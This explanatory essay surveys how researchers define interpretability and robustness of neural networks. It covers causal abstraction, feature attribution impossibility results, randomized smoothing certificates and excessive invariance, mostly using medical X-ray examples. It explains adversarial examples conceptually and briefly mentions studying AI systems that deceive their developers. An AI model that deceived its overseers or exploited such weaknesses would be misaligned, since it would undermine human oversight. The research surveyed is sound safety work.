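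| Question | Linear model | Tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many steps does it take by hand? | 2,000 | At most 5 | 39 |
| Does each part have a plain meaning? | Yes | Yes | Not the middle neurons |
| Will training find the best model of its kind? | Yes, with enough data | Not always | No guarantee |
| Can someone rewrite it as rules in medical terms? | Yes | Yes | Yes, with up to eight rules |

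The network with three middle neurons can be written as eight if-then rules. Each middle neuron passes on either a positive value or zero, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations, and within each combination the whole network reduces to a linear formula. Read literally, Zhang and colleagues' definition would therefore admit all three models. It would also admit far larger networks with astronomically many rules, because it does not exclude overwhelming explanations. The X-ray network would still fail, because radiologists do not reason in pixels.

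Lipton concludes that neither linear models nor decision trees are inherently interpretable, and that anyone who claims a model is interpretable should say which kind of interpretability they mean. He thinks deep networks have the advantage for some post-hoc explanations, because they learn rich internal representations that researchers can visualise or use to find similar cases.

Experiments with people also show that the definition can matter. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had fully tried. Each participant worked out by hand the output of a decision tree, a logistic regression and a tiny neural network, using made-up data with two to five inputs. They then predicted what each model would output if one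 input changed slightly. Guessing would be right half the time on either task.

| Model | Ran it correctly | Predicted the answer after a change | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Tiny network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Participants did best with the tree on both tasks, but whether logistic regression is more interpretable than the network depends on the task. When participants ran the models, the difference between these two was small enough to be chance. When they predicted the answer after a change, they did clearly better with logistic regression, and their results with the network were not reliably better than guessing. It seems people can follow a calculation step by step without getting much sense of how its answer would change, which a doctor would often want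 to know.

Slack and colleagues used meaningless data so that nobody could benefit from knowing the subject, which means their results can't show how doctors would do with medical models. Some participants also needed more than half an hour to run a network with only a handful of neurons, so nobody could run the X-ray network this way.

### The dispute over "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found that even the narrower term "mechanistic interpretability" is used with four different meanings.

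In the strict technical sense, interpretability is research that discovers causal mechanisms inside a network. For example, a language model given "ABABA" can predict "B" with the help of components called induction heads, which find an earlier "A" and what followed it. Some researchers want a stricter definition that requires the complete causal path from input to output. The work on induction heads would not qualify, because it does not explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern.

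Any study of a network's activations or weights is mechanistic in the loose technical sense. Training a probe on the X-ray network would qualify, but it would not be mechanistic in the strict sense, because a probe does not establish a cause.

The other two meanings are social. Some people use the term for any work that members of a particular research community produce, and others use it for all interpretability research.

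Chris Olah, who began publishing on circuits with colleagues at OpenAI in 2020, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish that work from saliency maps, which many researchers had begun to doubt. The distinction made sense for image networks, where saliency maps were the dominant method. The group then turned to language models, which other researchers had been studying for years with probes and, in some cases, causal interventions. Many of the newcomers worried that AI might threaten human survival, and they shared their results on forums and in chat groups that the established researchers did not read. The established researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing their methods.

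By then it was hard to draw a technical boundary between mechanistic interpretability and other interpretability research. In a popular 2022 guide, the researcher Neel Nanda wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. He counted activation patching, a technique for intervening on a network's internal values, as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited for it. Mechanistic researchers have since returned to using attribution methods of the kind behind saliency maps, although Olah had coined the term to exclude them. Meanwhile, established researchers adopted the label, partly because it attracted students and grants.

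Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the field they describe, and they sort papers into communities by the lead authors' backgrounds and contacts, which leaves room for judgement. But the confusion they report has a practical effect on readers, who can't assume from the word "mechanistic" in a title that anyone tested the claim by intervening on the network. Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, now use the term for a field that unites once separate communities. They count work from the 1980s as part of its history and describe its scope and standards as "still evolving".

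### Doing without a definition

Some critics think the search for a definition is a distraction. Krishnan (2020) argues, in a passage quoted by Casper in *EIS II*, that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as removing a bias, which may not require anything that looks like an interpretation. Interpretability is only one possible solution, she says, and researchers who treat the lack of it as the problem overlook the others. Where possible, they should talk about the goals directly.

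Casper illustrates this with a parable based on a 2015 scandal in which Google's image software labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. In the parable, Alice works hard to find the neurons responsible. A colleague then edits the network as her analysis suggests, and it begins to label gorillas as people. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, sees that the training data contains very few Black people. He suggests retraining on better data, which mostly fixes the problem.

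The gap in the data was real, but the two repairs are invented, so the parable shows only what could happen. One reader pointed out that Google's actual solution, at least as of 2018, was to stop the software from labelling anything as a gorilla. That fits Krishnan's argument well enough, since it required no interpretation, but it was a poor repair because the software could no longer recognise gorillas.

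Krishnan's advice works best when people already know what is wrong. Bob, for example, knew which mistake to look for. The pneumonia researchers knew about the asthma rule, but they found similar errors only by reading the later model's curves, so a repair aimed at that rule would have missed them. Her approach also works poorly when the goal is understanding, for example when a scientist wants to learn something from a model. Her qualifier "where possible" allows for such cases, but they are central to the argument that testing is not enough.

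Casper goes further and no longer cares about any particular definition, though he once planned to define an interpretability tool as any method that helps people predict or describe something new about a system. He argues that, for an engineer, a circuit analysis is interchangeable with a test score, an adversarial example or an observation about the training data, because all of them provide information. He says engineers should judge them by how much they help to design, repair or use a model. He adds that studying mechanisms is not uniquely useful even against systems that deceive their developers, but leaves the argument for that to a later post.

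A reader objected that early electric cars were worse than petrol cars in almost every way, and that people were right to judge them more leniently while the technology developed. This is a fair argument for funding research into circuits, but not for relying on circuit analysis in hospitals or cars today.

The bigger problem with Casper's position is that it makes the safety question trivial. If a test score counts as interpretability, then interpretability obviously makes networks safer, because testing does. The disputed claim is that seeing how a network works reveals or prevents errors that testing leaves in place, and nobody can check that claim without distinguishing interpretability from testing. Casper is right to demand that researchers compare methods on the same task, but this comparison depends on the same distinction. To find out whether Alice's method beats Bob's, researchers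 have to record which of them looked inside the network.

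## Can interpretability be defined mathematically?

Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of interpretability depends on the word "understandable", and nobody can calculate whether something is understandable. Several groups have tried to replace the word with a condition that a mathematician could check. Murphy claimed in 2023 that interpretability has no universal mathematical definition and never will. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) quotes this claim and then proposes a definition. Other proposals define interpretability by the error rate of an explanation's recipient, the amount of computation needed to produce an explanation, or the effect of tampering with a network's internal states.

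### A drop in somebody's error

Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures*, start from the idea that an interpretation should help its recipient do a task better. The recipient can be a person or a simple program. Let $e(M)$ be the recipient's expected error on some chosen set of cases, and $e(M_I)$ the error after the recipient has received information $I$. The procedure that supplied the information is δ-interpretable if

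$$e(M_I) \le \delta \cdot e(M)$$

The closer δ is to zero, the more interpretable the procedure.

One case involves predicting patients' future medical costs. A simple linear model that sorted diagnoses into 32 groups had an average error equal to 103.64 percent of average spending. A more complex model with 264 groups had an error of 96.52 percent. When researchers added 19 of the detailed groups to the simple model, its error fell to 95.83 percent, so δ = 95.83 / 103.64 ≈ 0.925. In another case, the recipient was an engineer at a chip factory. After reading a short list of rules learned from production data, he found and fixed a problem with some gas flows. The share of wafers that met the specification rose from 80 to 81 percent, so the error fell from 20 to 19 percent and δ was 0.95.

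The definition connects interpretability to usefulness, and anyone who can measure errors can apply it. But it doesn't require the information to be true of any particular network. Dhurandhar and colleagues explicitly allow an "oracle" that provides helpful hints without deriving them from a network. They also apply the formula to defensive distillation, a training technique meant to protect networks from adversarial examples. In that case the information went to a network, and nobody learned anything about how the network worked. The network became 27 percent more error-prone on ordinary images of digits but lost less accuracy on altered images.

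The asthma rule shows why the choice of cases matters for safety. If a doctor learned from a program that asthmatics with pneumonia rarely die, she would predict deaths under usual care more accurately, so the program would count as interpretable. The formula gives the right result only if the chosen cases are patients sent home.

### The cost of answering a question

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) measure how much computation it takes to answer questions about a model's decisions. They study models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output.

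Suppose a hospital gives a patient 3 points for low blood pressure, 2 for fever and 1 for being over 65, and flags anyone with 3 points or more. A patient with all three has 6 points. One question is how many of these facts would have to change for the hospital not to flag her. The answer is two, because normal blood pressure alone would still leave her with 3 points. Another question is which facts guarantee the decision. Low blood pressure does so by itself, because it brings 3 points. A third question is how many of the eight possible combinations of these facts lead to a flag, and the answer is five.

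A model that adds up points like this is a perceptron, a network with no middle layers. The first two questions are easy to answer for a perceptron, however many inputs it has, because a computer can sort the inputs by their points and work down from the largest. Sorting doesn't work for a network with middle layers, because the effect of one input depends on the others. In the worst case, the running time of every known method for these networks grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

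Barceló and colleagues call one class of models more interpretable than another, for a given question, if the question falls into an easier complexity class. They compared perceptrons and multilayer networks with decision diagrams, which are a generalisation of decision trees:

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that alters the answer? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
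| Do these facts guarantee the answer? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many inputs get a "yes"? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial time" means the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in every case. For a coNP-complete problem, it can quickly check a counterexample. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder, since even checking a proposed solution can be slow. #P-complete problems require counting all the solutions.

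The results support the common belief that trees and linear models are more interpretable than deep networks. They don't settle which of the two simpler kinds is better, because each is more interpretable on one question. Even for an ordinary decision tree, finding the shortest sufficient reason is NP-complete. Using a finer theory and an unproven but plausible assumption about complexity classes, Barceló and colleagues also showed that networks with 6 layers are more interpretable than networks with 36 for finding the smallest change. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) has since applied the approach to combinations of several models, and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) has applied it to close relatives of the readable pneumonia model.

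This approach considers the worst case in a whole class of models, so a hospital can't use it to determine whether its own network is interpretable. It also measures how much computation an explanation takes. A computer can explain a linear model with 1,000 inputs almost instantly, but a doctor might learn nothing from the explanation. Barceló and colleagues say that they don't consider their notion of interpretability definitive and that the ranking depends on which questions one picks.

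### Two routes to the same answer

Barbiero and colleagues bring the user back in. They call a model interpretable to a user if the model and the user reach the same answer from the same input, a condition they name inference equivariance. Their example is an unknown function with two yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output, applied to pictures of zeros and ones. Someone guesses that the first input means "this is a one", the second means "this is red" and the output means "this is even". To test the guess on a zero that isn't red, one can take two routes:

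1. Run the function on the inputs (0, 0). It outputs 1, which translates as "even".
2. Translate the inputs first, which gives "not a one, not red". The user concludes that the digit is a zero and therefore even.

The routes agree. If $m$ is the model, $h$ the user's reasoning and $\tau$ the translation, the model is interpretable to that user when

$$\tau(m(x)) = h(\tau(x)) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

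If the equation holds for only some inputs, the model is partly interpretable.

The difficulty is checking that the equation holds for every input. A black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has $2^{100}$ possible versions, or about $10^{30}$. Checking a billion of them each second would take about 40 trillion years, so direct checking is hopeless. (The number of versions is still far smaller than the number of atoms in the observable universe, though Barbiero and colleagues say it is larger.) Testing the equation on a sample of pictures doesn't guarantee that it holds for the rest.

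They propose checking it on a few concepts instead of pixels. If ten yes-or-no concepts contain everything in the picture that matters for the task, there are only $2^{10}$ = 1,024 combinations to check. They prove that such a shortcut works exactly when the concepts lose no relevant information and the translation is sound, meaning that "red" applies to the same objects in the model's vocabulary as in the user's.

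For the X-ray network, these conditions assume that much of the problem is already solved. Some part of the system still has to turn pixels into concepts such as "fluid in the left lung", and a doctor can't verify that it does so correctly on every possible scan. A wrong translation can also go unnoticed. In one of the paper's examples, the two routes agree even though the model has swapped the meanings of "zero" and "one".

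It is also unclear what $h$ should be. If it is a doctor's own medical judgement, the program that rated asthmatics as low-risk fails the test even though its rule was readable, because she would rate them as high-risk. If $h$ is instead her prediction of the program's output, the program passes. The second reading is more useful for safety, because the first would count a model as less interpretable whenever its output differed from the user's judgement, even when the user was wrong.

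*The Standard Interpretable Model*, which has the same lead author, replaces this single equation with a procedure for deriving conditions from assumptions about the user. For a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, it sets out three:

- The model's concepts must agree with the user's. If someone edits a picture to make an apple bigger, the model's score for "size" must go up too.
- The concepts must determine the output. If the model calls something an apple because it is small and round, changing the background must not change the answer.
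- The model may combine concepts only in ways the user can follow, which rules out a condition with a thousand parts.

Each condition becomes a mathematical constraint, and the amount by which a model violates it measures how uninterpretable the model is. The second condition would expose the X-ray networks that recognised hospitals if someone changed the hospital's traces in an image without changing the medical findings. The asthma rule is readable and, as expected, satisfies all three conditions. A different kind of user would need different conditions. The paper compares this to geometry, where changing Euclid's postulates produces another consistent geometry.

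### Swapping internal states

A network can give the same answers as an algorithm without computing them in the same way. Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, is meant to detect the difference. Roughly, a network implements an algorithm if changing the network's internal states has the same effect as changing the corresponding variables in the algorithm.

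Consider a network that sees four items and says whether the first pair and the second pair are alike in one respect: either both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm would check the first pair, check the second pair and compare the results. To find out whether the network works this way, a researcher could do the following:

1. Give the network "cat, cat, dog, dog". Both pairs match, so the answer is yes.
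2. Give it "cat, fox, dog, dog" and save the activations thought to record whether the first pair matches. Here they should record "no".
3. Run the first input again, but replace those activations with the saved ones.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction. With "no" for the first pair and "yes" for the second, the answer should now be no.

The researcher repeats this with many inputs and counts how often the network and the algorithm agree:

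$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,N(x_i;\, s \leftarrow s(x'_i)) = A(x_i;\, v \leftarrow v(x'_i))\,\big]$$

Here $N$ is the network, $A$ the algorithm, $s$ the activations, $v$ the matching step of the algorithm, $x_i$ the original input and $x'_i$ the input that supplies the replacement. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. Agreement is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because it shows that the network uses the information. It doesn't show whether a person could follow the algorithm, which might have thousands of steps.

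Researchers also have to decide where to look. A network may not store "the first pair matches" in any particular neuron, so they use a mathematical map to rewrite the activations in new coordinates, swap some of those and convert back. They usually allow only linear maps, which in this method amount to rotations and reflections. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, and under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task.

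The assumptions suggest why. If no layer loses information about the input, a complicated enough map can recover the exact input from the activations. If the activations can be set to produce any possible output, the map can supply the setting that produces the output the algorithm requires. The map then works like an enormous lookup table, so a perfect score reflects the map more than the network.

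Sutter and colleagues also showed that computers can find such maps in practice. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to somebody, and should continue with "Juana". With a flexible map, models of several sizes matched a simple algorithm for this task perfectly even before training, when their weights were random. Some small models failed to learn the task but still matched the algorithm after training, though never perfectly. On the matching-pairs task, linear maps suggested that a network's third layer no longer held the relevant steps in usable form, but this difference between layers disappeared with flexible maps.

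One defence is to test the map on new material. When Sutter and colleagues fitted the map on one set of names and tested it on another, the score was low. But their flexible maps did work on new examples of the kind they had been fitted to, so the result depends on how different the new material is. A second defence is to use only linear maps, whose scores followed the models' real ability more closely. That is sensible if networks store information linearly, but there is good evidence that they sometimes don't. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps in this case but admit that they can't justify the preference formally.

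### One alarm, 45,702 explanations

Restricting the map doesn't guarantee a single answer either. For example, an alarm that sounds when exactly one of two sensors, A and B, is on computes a function called XOR. It could check that at least one sensor is on and that they aren't both on. It could also check whether only A is on and whether only B is on, and sound in either case.

| Sensor A | Sensor B | A or B | A and B | Only A | Only B | Alarm |
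|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods give the right answer for every row but use different intermediate steps. An engineer who looks inside a network wants to know which steps it uses.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR perfectly. With two middle layers of three neurons each, it was small enough for them to try every possible circuit. They followed two common research strategies.

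In the first, they looked for parts of the network, called circuits, that could do the whole job alone, and found 85. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logical steps, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total. One neuron can have several readings. Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, so it outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four rows. The neuron computes "A or B" if a researcher counts every value from 1 upwards as "true", and "A and B" if only 2 counts as true.

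The second strategy began with two candidate algorithms and used swaps to search for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether. This brings the total to 45,702 explanations that meet the field's standards, most of which contradict one another.

When Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with other networks, larger ones had more explanations. As the middle layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the first strategy rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation of its circuits, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one match from the second strategy. Preferring the simplest explanation still didn't single one out. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions, presumably because the network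 had less spare capacity.

XOR has only four possible inputs, which provide very little evidence for choosing among explanations. A language model faces vastly more inputs, which may rule out most of the rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models could differ but think somebody has to show it. They tested a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. The last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, so if the full network has any valid circuit, it has at least that many.

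They also ask whether a unique explanation is necessary. Physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Accepting more than one explanation of a network is also reasonable if an engineer only wants to predict what the alarm will do. It is riskier if she wants to repair the network by removing a step, because the explanations can differ on which neurons perform that step, or whether the network performs it at all.

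### Scores that fit opposite behaviours

Feature attribution methods score each input for its share in an output. Their designers often justify them by listing properties that a good set of scores should have and proving that the method has them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examined two such properties, which the popular methods SHAP and Integrated Gradients share. *Completeness* means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output $f(x)$ and its average output on some baseline, such as a black image:

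$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the score of input $j$ and $X$ is drawn from the baseline. *Linearity* means that if a model only adds up separate contributions from its inputs, each input gets the score it would get alone.

A user can't tell from these properties how a model's output would change if an input changed slightly. Suppose two models each calculate a risk score from one blood test. Both give 0 at the baseline test result of 0 and 1 at a patient's result of 1. Because the test is the only input, completeness requires its attribution score to be 1 − 0 = 1 in both models. But the first model's risk score might rise steadily with the test result, while the second's rises to 2 at a result of 0.5 and then falls, reaching 1 at the patient's result. A slightly higher result would then raise the patient's risk score in the first model and lower it in the second.

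Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is a general problem for models as flexible as neural networks. Suppose someone uses the scores to decide whether an X-ray network is sensitive to a watermark. Let the sensitivity of her method be its chance of detecting this when it is true, and the specificity its chance of clearing the network when it is false, both in the worst case. For any complete and linear attribution method,

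$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

She could do equally well by tossing a coin, which gives 0.5 + 0.5.

A worst-case theorem leaves open whether the scores work for the networks people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and checked the scores against what happened when they changed the inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing. Simpler methods that look only at a model's behaviour close to the example sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method beat guessing by much on images. The image test may be a little unfair because it concerned individual pixels, and people usually look at regions of a saliency map. However, the theorem also extends to groups of inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even on some very simple functions, but it offers some hope with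 a positive result for scores assigned to groups.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times. For example, one can test whether the watermark matters by changing it and seeing whether the diagnosis changes. This is good advice, but, as with the asthma rule, somebody has to suspect the problem first. People had hoped that saliency maps would reveal shortcuts nobody had thought of.

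### Defining the claim instead

In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) try to make individual claims precise without first defining interpretability. They want researchers to state what quantity they are trying to find, what they would have to change in the network to find it, and which rival explanations their evidence can't exclude. They compare this last problem to finding out which of two iron filings is magnetised. A magnet will show this, but looking at the filings or weighing them won't.

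They sort claims into three levels, using the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests:

- *Association.* A probe predicts from the activations whether the model will refuse, which doesn't show that the model uses that information.
- *Intervention.* Researchers change the activations and the model refuses more often. This shows that the change affects refusal on the prompts they tried, but not that they have found the only mechanism or that it will work against new attacks.
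- *Counterfactual.* The model complied with a particular harmful request, and researchers claim that a particular change would have made it refuse.

Evidence from one level doesn't support claims at a higher one. Joshi and colleagues think interpretability researchers often break this rule. For example, they may claim that a sparse autoencoder has found the network's real concepts when they have shown only that a small number of features can reconstruct its activations. If removing a circuit changes a behaviour, the circuit affects that behaviour, but another circuit might affect it too, as in the XOR network.

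They regard counterfactual claims as largely impossible to verify without carefully controlled data. That may be too pessimistic for some claims, because a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with different activations. Their objection is more convincing when the claim uses human concepts. Testing whether the model would have refused "if it had recognised the request as harmful" requires knowing which activations amount to recognising harm.

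Murphy is probably right that interpretability will never have a universal definition, although nobody has proved it. Dhurandhar and colleagues' definition requires someone to choose a recipient and a set of cases, and Barceló and colleagues' definition requires a question. Barbiero and colleagues' definition requires a user, and they concede that it isn't universal. Causal abstraction requires a restriction on the map. These choices depend on what the explanation is for, so they can't be derived mathematically.

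Interpretability can be defined precisely once someone has chosen the concepts that a network's decisions should depend on. For example, a hospital could require that a network's diagnosis from an X-ray stay the same whenever a list of medical findings stays the same, whatever else changes in the image. Engineers could test this on thousands of edited scans and report how often the network fails. The result would be only as good as the list, because a network that responded to an important finding the doctors had left out would fail the test.

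## Why is robustness hard to define?

A hospital that requires a diagnosis to stay the same while other things in the image change is already asking for a kind of robustness. Researchers have an exact definition of one narrow kind, called local robustness. A network $f$ is locally robust at an input $x$ if it gives the same label to every input within a distance ε:

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon$$

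For an X-ray, $x$ is the list of pixel values, and the double bars denote the size of a change. If an attacker can find an adversarial example within the limit, the network is not locally robust at that X-ray. The formula is precise, but someone has to choose how to measure the size of a change, and that choice can determine whether the network counts as robust.

### One classifier, two verdicts

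A linear classifier shows this without the complications of a deep network. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, adds the products and a constant, and outputs "pneumonia" if the total is positive. For one X-ray the total is 1, and ε is 0.03.

One common measure of a change is the largest change to any single pixel. Under this measure, an attacker may change every pixel by 0.03. She darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens the others, so that every change lowers the score:

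$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.03 = 3$$

The score falls from 1 to −2, and the diagnosis flips.

The other common measure is Euclidean distance, which squares the change to each pixel, adds up the squares and takes the square root. With a total limit of 0.03, the attacker's best plan is to change every pixel by 0.0003, because $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.0003^2} = 0.03$. The score then moves by only

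$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.0003 = 0.03$$

It falls to 0.97, and the diagnosis does not change. The classifier is therefore fragile by one measure and robust by the other, even though the X-ray and ε are the same.

The two limits are not directly comparable, since changing every pixel by 0.03 produces a Euclidean distance of 3, and no single conversion rate would make them comparable. The ratio between the two distances is 100 here, but it would be 1,000 for a picture with a million pixels, and it also depends on how the attacker spreads the change. A third measure counts the altered pixels and ignores how much each one changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who may alter 20 pixels can move this classifier's score by at most 0.2.

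### A guarantee with a radius

Anyone can calculate the distance from an image to the nearest image that a linear classifier labels differently, but this calculation is impractical for a large deep network. Developers can instead test the network by attacking it, but a failed attack proves little, because stronger attacks have broken many defences that looked sound at first.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided this problem by building a new classifier around the network. It adds random noise to the X-ray many times, gives each noisy copy to the network and returns the most common answer. If the most common answer has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has probability $p_B$, no change with a Euclidean size below $R$ can alter the result:

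$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose that σ is 0.5 and that the network answers "pneumonia" on 90 percent of noisy copies and "no pneumonia" on the rest. Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is about −1.28, and

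$$R = 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64$$

The proof is based on the worst network that fits these percentages. When an attacker alters the X-ray, all the noisy copies shift with it, and some may cross into the region that the network labels "no pneumonia". The most copies cross if the boundary is flat and at right angles to the shift. Even then, a change of size 0.5 leaves about 61 percent of the copies on the "pneumonia" side, and the share falls to 50 percent only at 0.64. Because such a network could exist, nobody can prove a larger radius from the percentages alone.

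Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The certified column gives the share of photographs that the classifier labelled correctly with at least the stated radius:

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Larger radii call for more noise, which makes the classifier less accurate on unaltered photographs.

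The guarantee is impressive because it assumes nothing about the underlying network, but it has limits. It covers only the vote over noisy copies, so the network on its own may be as fragile as before. The probabilities are also estimates. For each photograph, Cohen and colleagues ran the network on 100,000 noisy copies, which took 110 seconds, and accepted a 0.1 percent chance of certifying too large a radius. The theorem also concerns only whether the answer changes, so a wrong diagnosis can have a large radius too.

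The radius also covers only changes that are small in Euclidean distance. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values. Shifting every value by 2 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255 gives a Euclidean distance of about 3.04, slightly more than the largest radius in the table. A small change in lighting could easily exceed that radius.

### Which inputs have to be stable?

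Local robustness concerns one input at a time, but a hospital wants to know whether the network as a whole is robust. Hornischer (2025) proved in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* that the obvious requirement for the whole network, local robustness with the same ε at every realistic X-ray, is self-defeating under a fairly plausible assumption.

Suppose that a healthy X-ray can be turned into one with severe pneumonia through a series of realistic X-rays, each less than ε from the one before. A network labels the first "no pneumonia". To be robust there, it must give the second the same label, and so on to the last. A network can therefore be robust throughout the series only if it gives every X-ray in it the same label. Hornischer derives a more general result, without assuming such a series, from four principles about robustness and trustworthiness that each look reasonable on their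 own.

He considers letting ε vary from one input to another, but finds this too weak, because a network could then count as robust at an X-ray where only immeasurably small changes were safe. He thinks a definition based on probabilities is more promising. In practice, researchers usually report a simpler measure, the share of test images with at least a given radius, as in the ImageNet table. Reporting a share is sensible because some patients are borderline cases and a useful network has to change its answer somewhere. But the share depends on the test images, so the same network would get a lower figure at a hospital with many borderline patients.

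Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021), in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, show how many such choices go into a single robustness score. The score can average over all possible images or give more weight to likely ones, and it can allow any altered image or only realistic ones. An attacker may use an image that no scanner could have produced, so a developer who fears attacks should allow any image. A developer who worries only about gradual changes in the images may need only realistic ones.

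Tibo and colleagues also separate robustness from accuracy. On their account, a classifier that answers "pneumonia" whatever it sees is as robust as possible, so robustness alone does not make a network safe. They prove a simple rule connecting the two. Suppose a network is right on 90 percent of ordinary X-rays, and a random disturbance changes the network's answer in 5 percent of cases and the correct answer in 2 percent. The network must then be right on at least 90 − 5 − 2 = 83 percent of disturbed X-rays. Most work on adversarial examples assumes that small changes never alter the correct answer, which in effect sets the 2 percent figure to zero.

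### Changes that ought to alter the answer

That assumption can fail badly. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a radius of 1 is enough to change 100 pixels by 25 brightness steps each. A distant pedestrian on a foggy road might cover 100 pixels of a black-and-white image and differ from the background by 25 steps. An attacker could then erase her without leaving that radius. If the smoothed classifier had a certified radius of 1 at this image, it would provably give the same answer with or without her.

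In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) used the term excessive invariance for a network's failure to react to something that matters. An ordinary adversarial example instead exploits a network's reaction to something irrelevant. The researchers built an image network that can also run backwards, from its internal values to a picture. They combined the values that determined its answer for one photograph with the values it ignored for another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it the same probabilities for all 1,000 categories as the first. They also searched for pictures that would fool a standard network in a similar way, and found them.

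Training for local robustness can make this worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen et al., 2019) reported that classifiers trained to resist small changes were more vulnerable to changes of meaning than undefended ones. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr et al., 2020) followed this up with human judges, using images of handwritten digits and a published network. The network had a mathematical certificate guaranteeing that, for at least 87 percent of test images, it would keep the right answer if no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

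One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, trying to turn each into a different digit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of edited and ordinary images. For 88 percent of the hand-edited digits, at least 70 percent of the people agreed on a new label. The certified network agreed with people on only 12 percent, about what it would score if it never changed its answer. An automated method, which moved each digit towards the most similar example of another digit, was less effective, and the network agreed with people on 63 percent of those images. The certificate was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed that the network's answer would stay the same in cases where it should have changed.

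A limit of 0.4 is very generous, but smaller limits also cause problems. Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained with limits below 0.1 did worse on the altered digits than an undefended network. In their example with photographs, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by the same Euclidean distance as adding random noise that people can't see, so any ε small enough to exclude the pineapple also excludes the harmless noise.

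A better measure of distance would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues explain that nobody should expect to find a perfect one, because constructing it would be as hard as solving the original diagnostic problem. A perfect measure would always place an image closer to others with the same correct label than to any with a different label, so anyone who had it could always classify a new X-ray correctly by finding the nearest labelled example. This may be the deepest difficulty in defining robustness, because a fully correct definition of "a change that shouldn't matter" requires knowing the right answer for every image.

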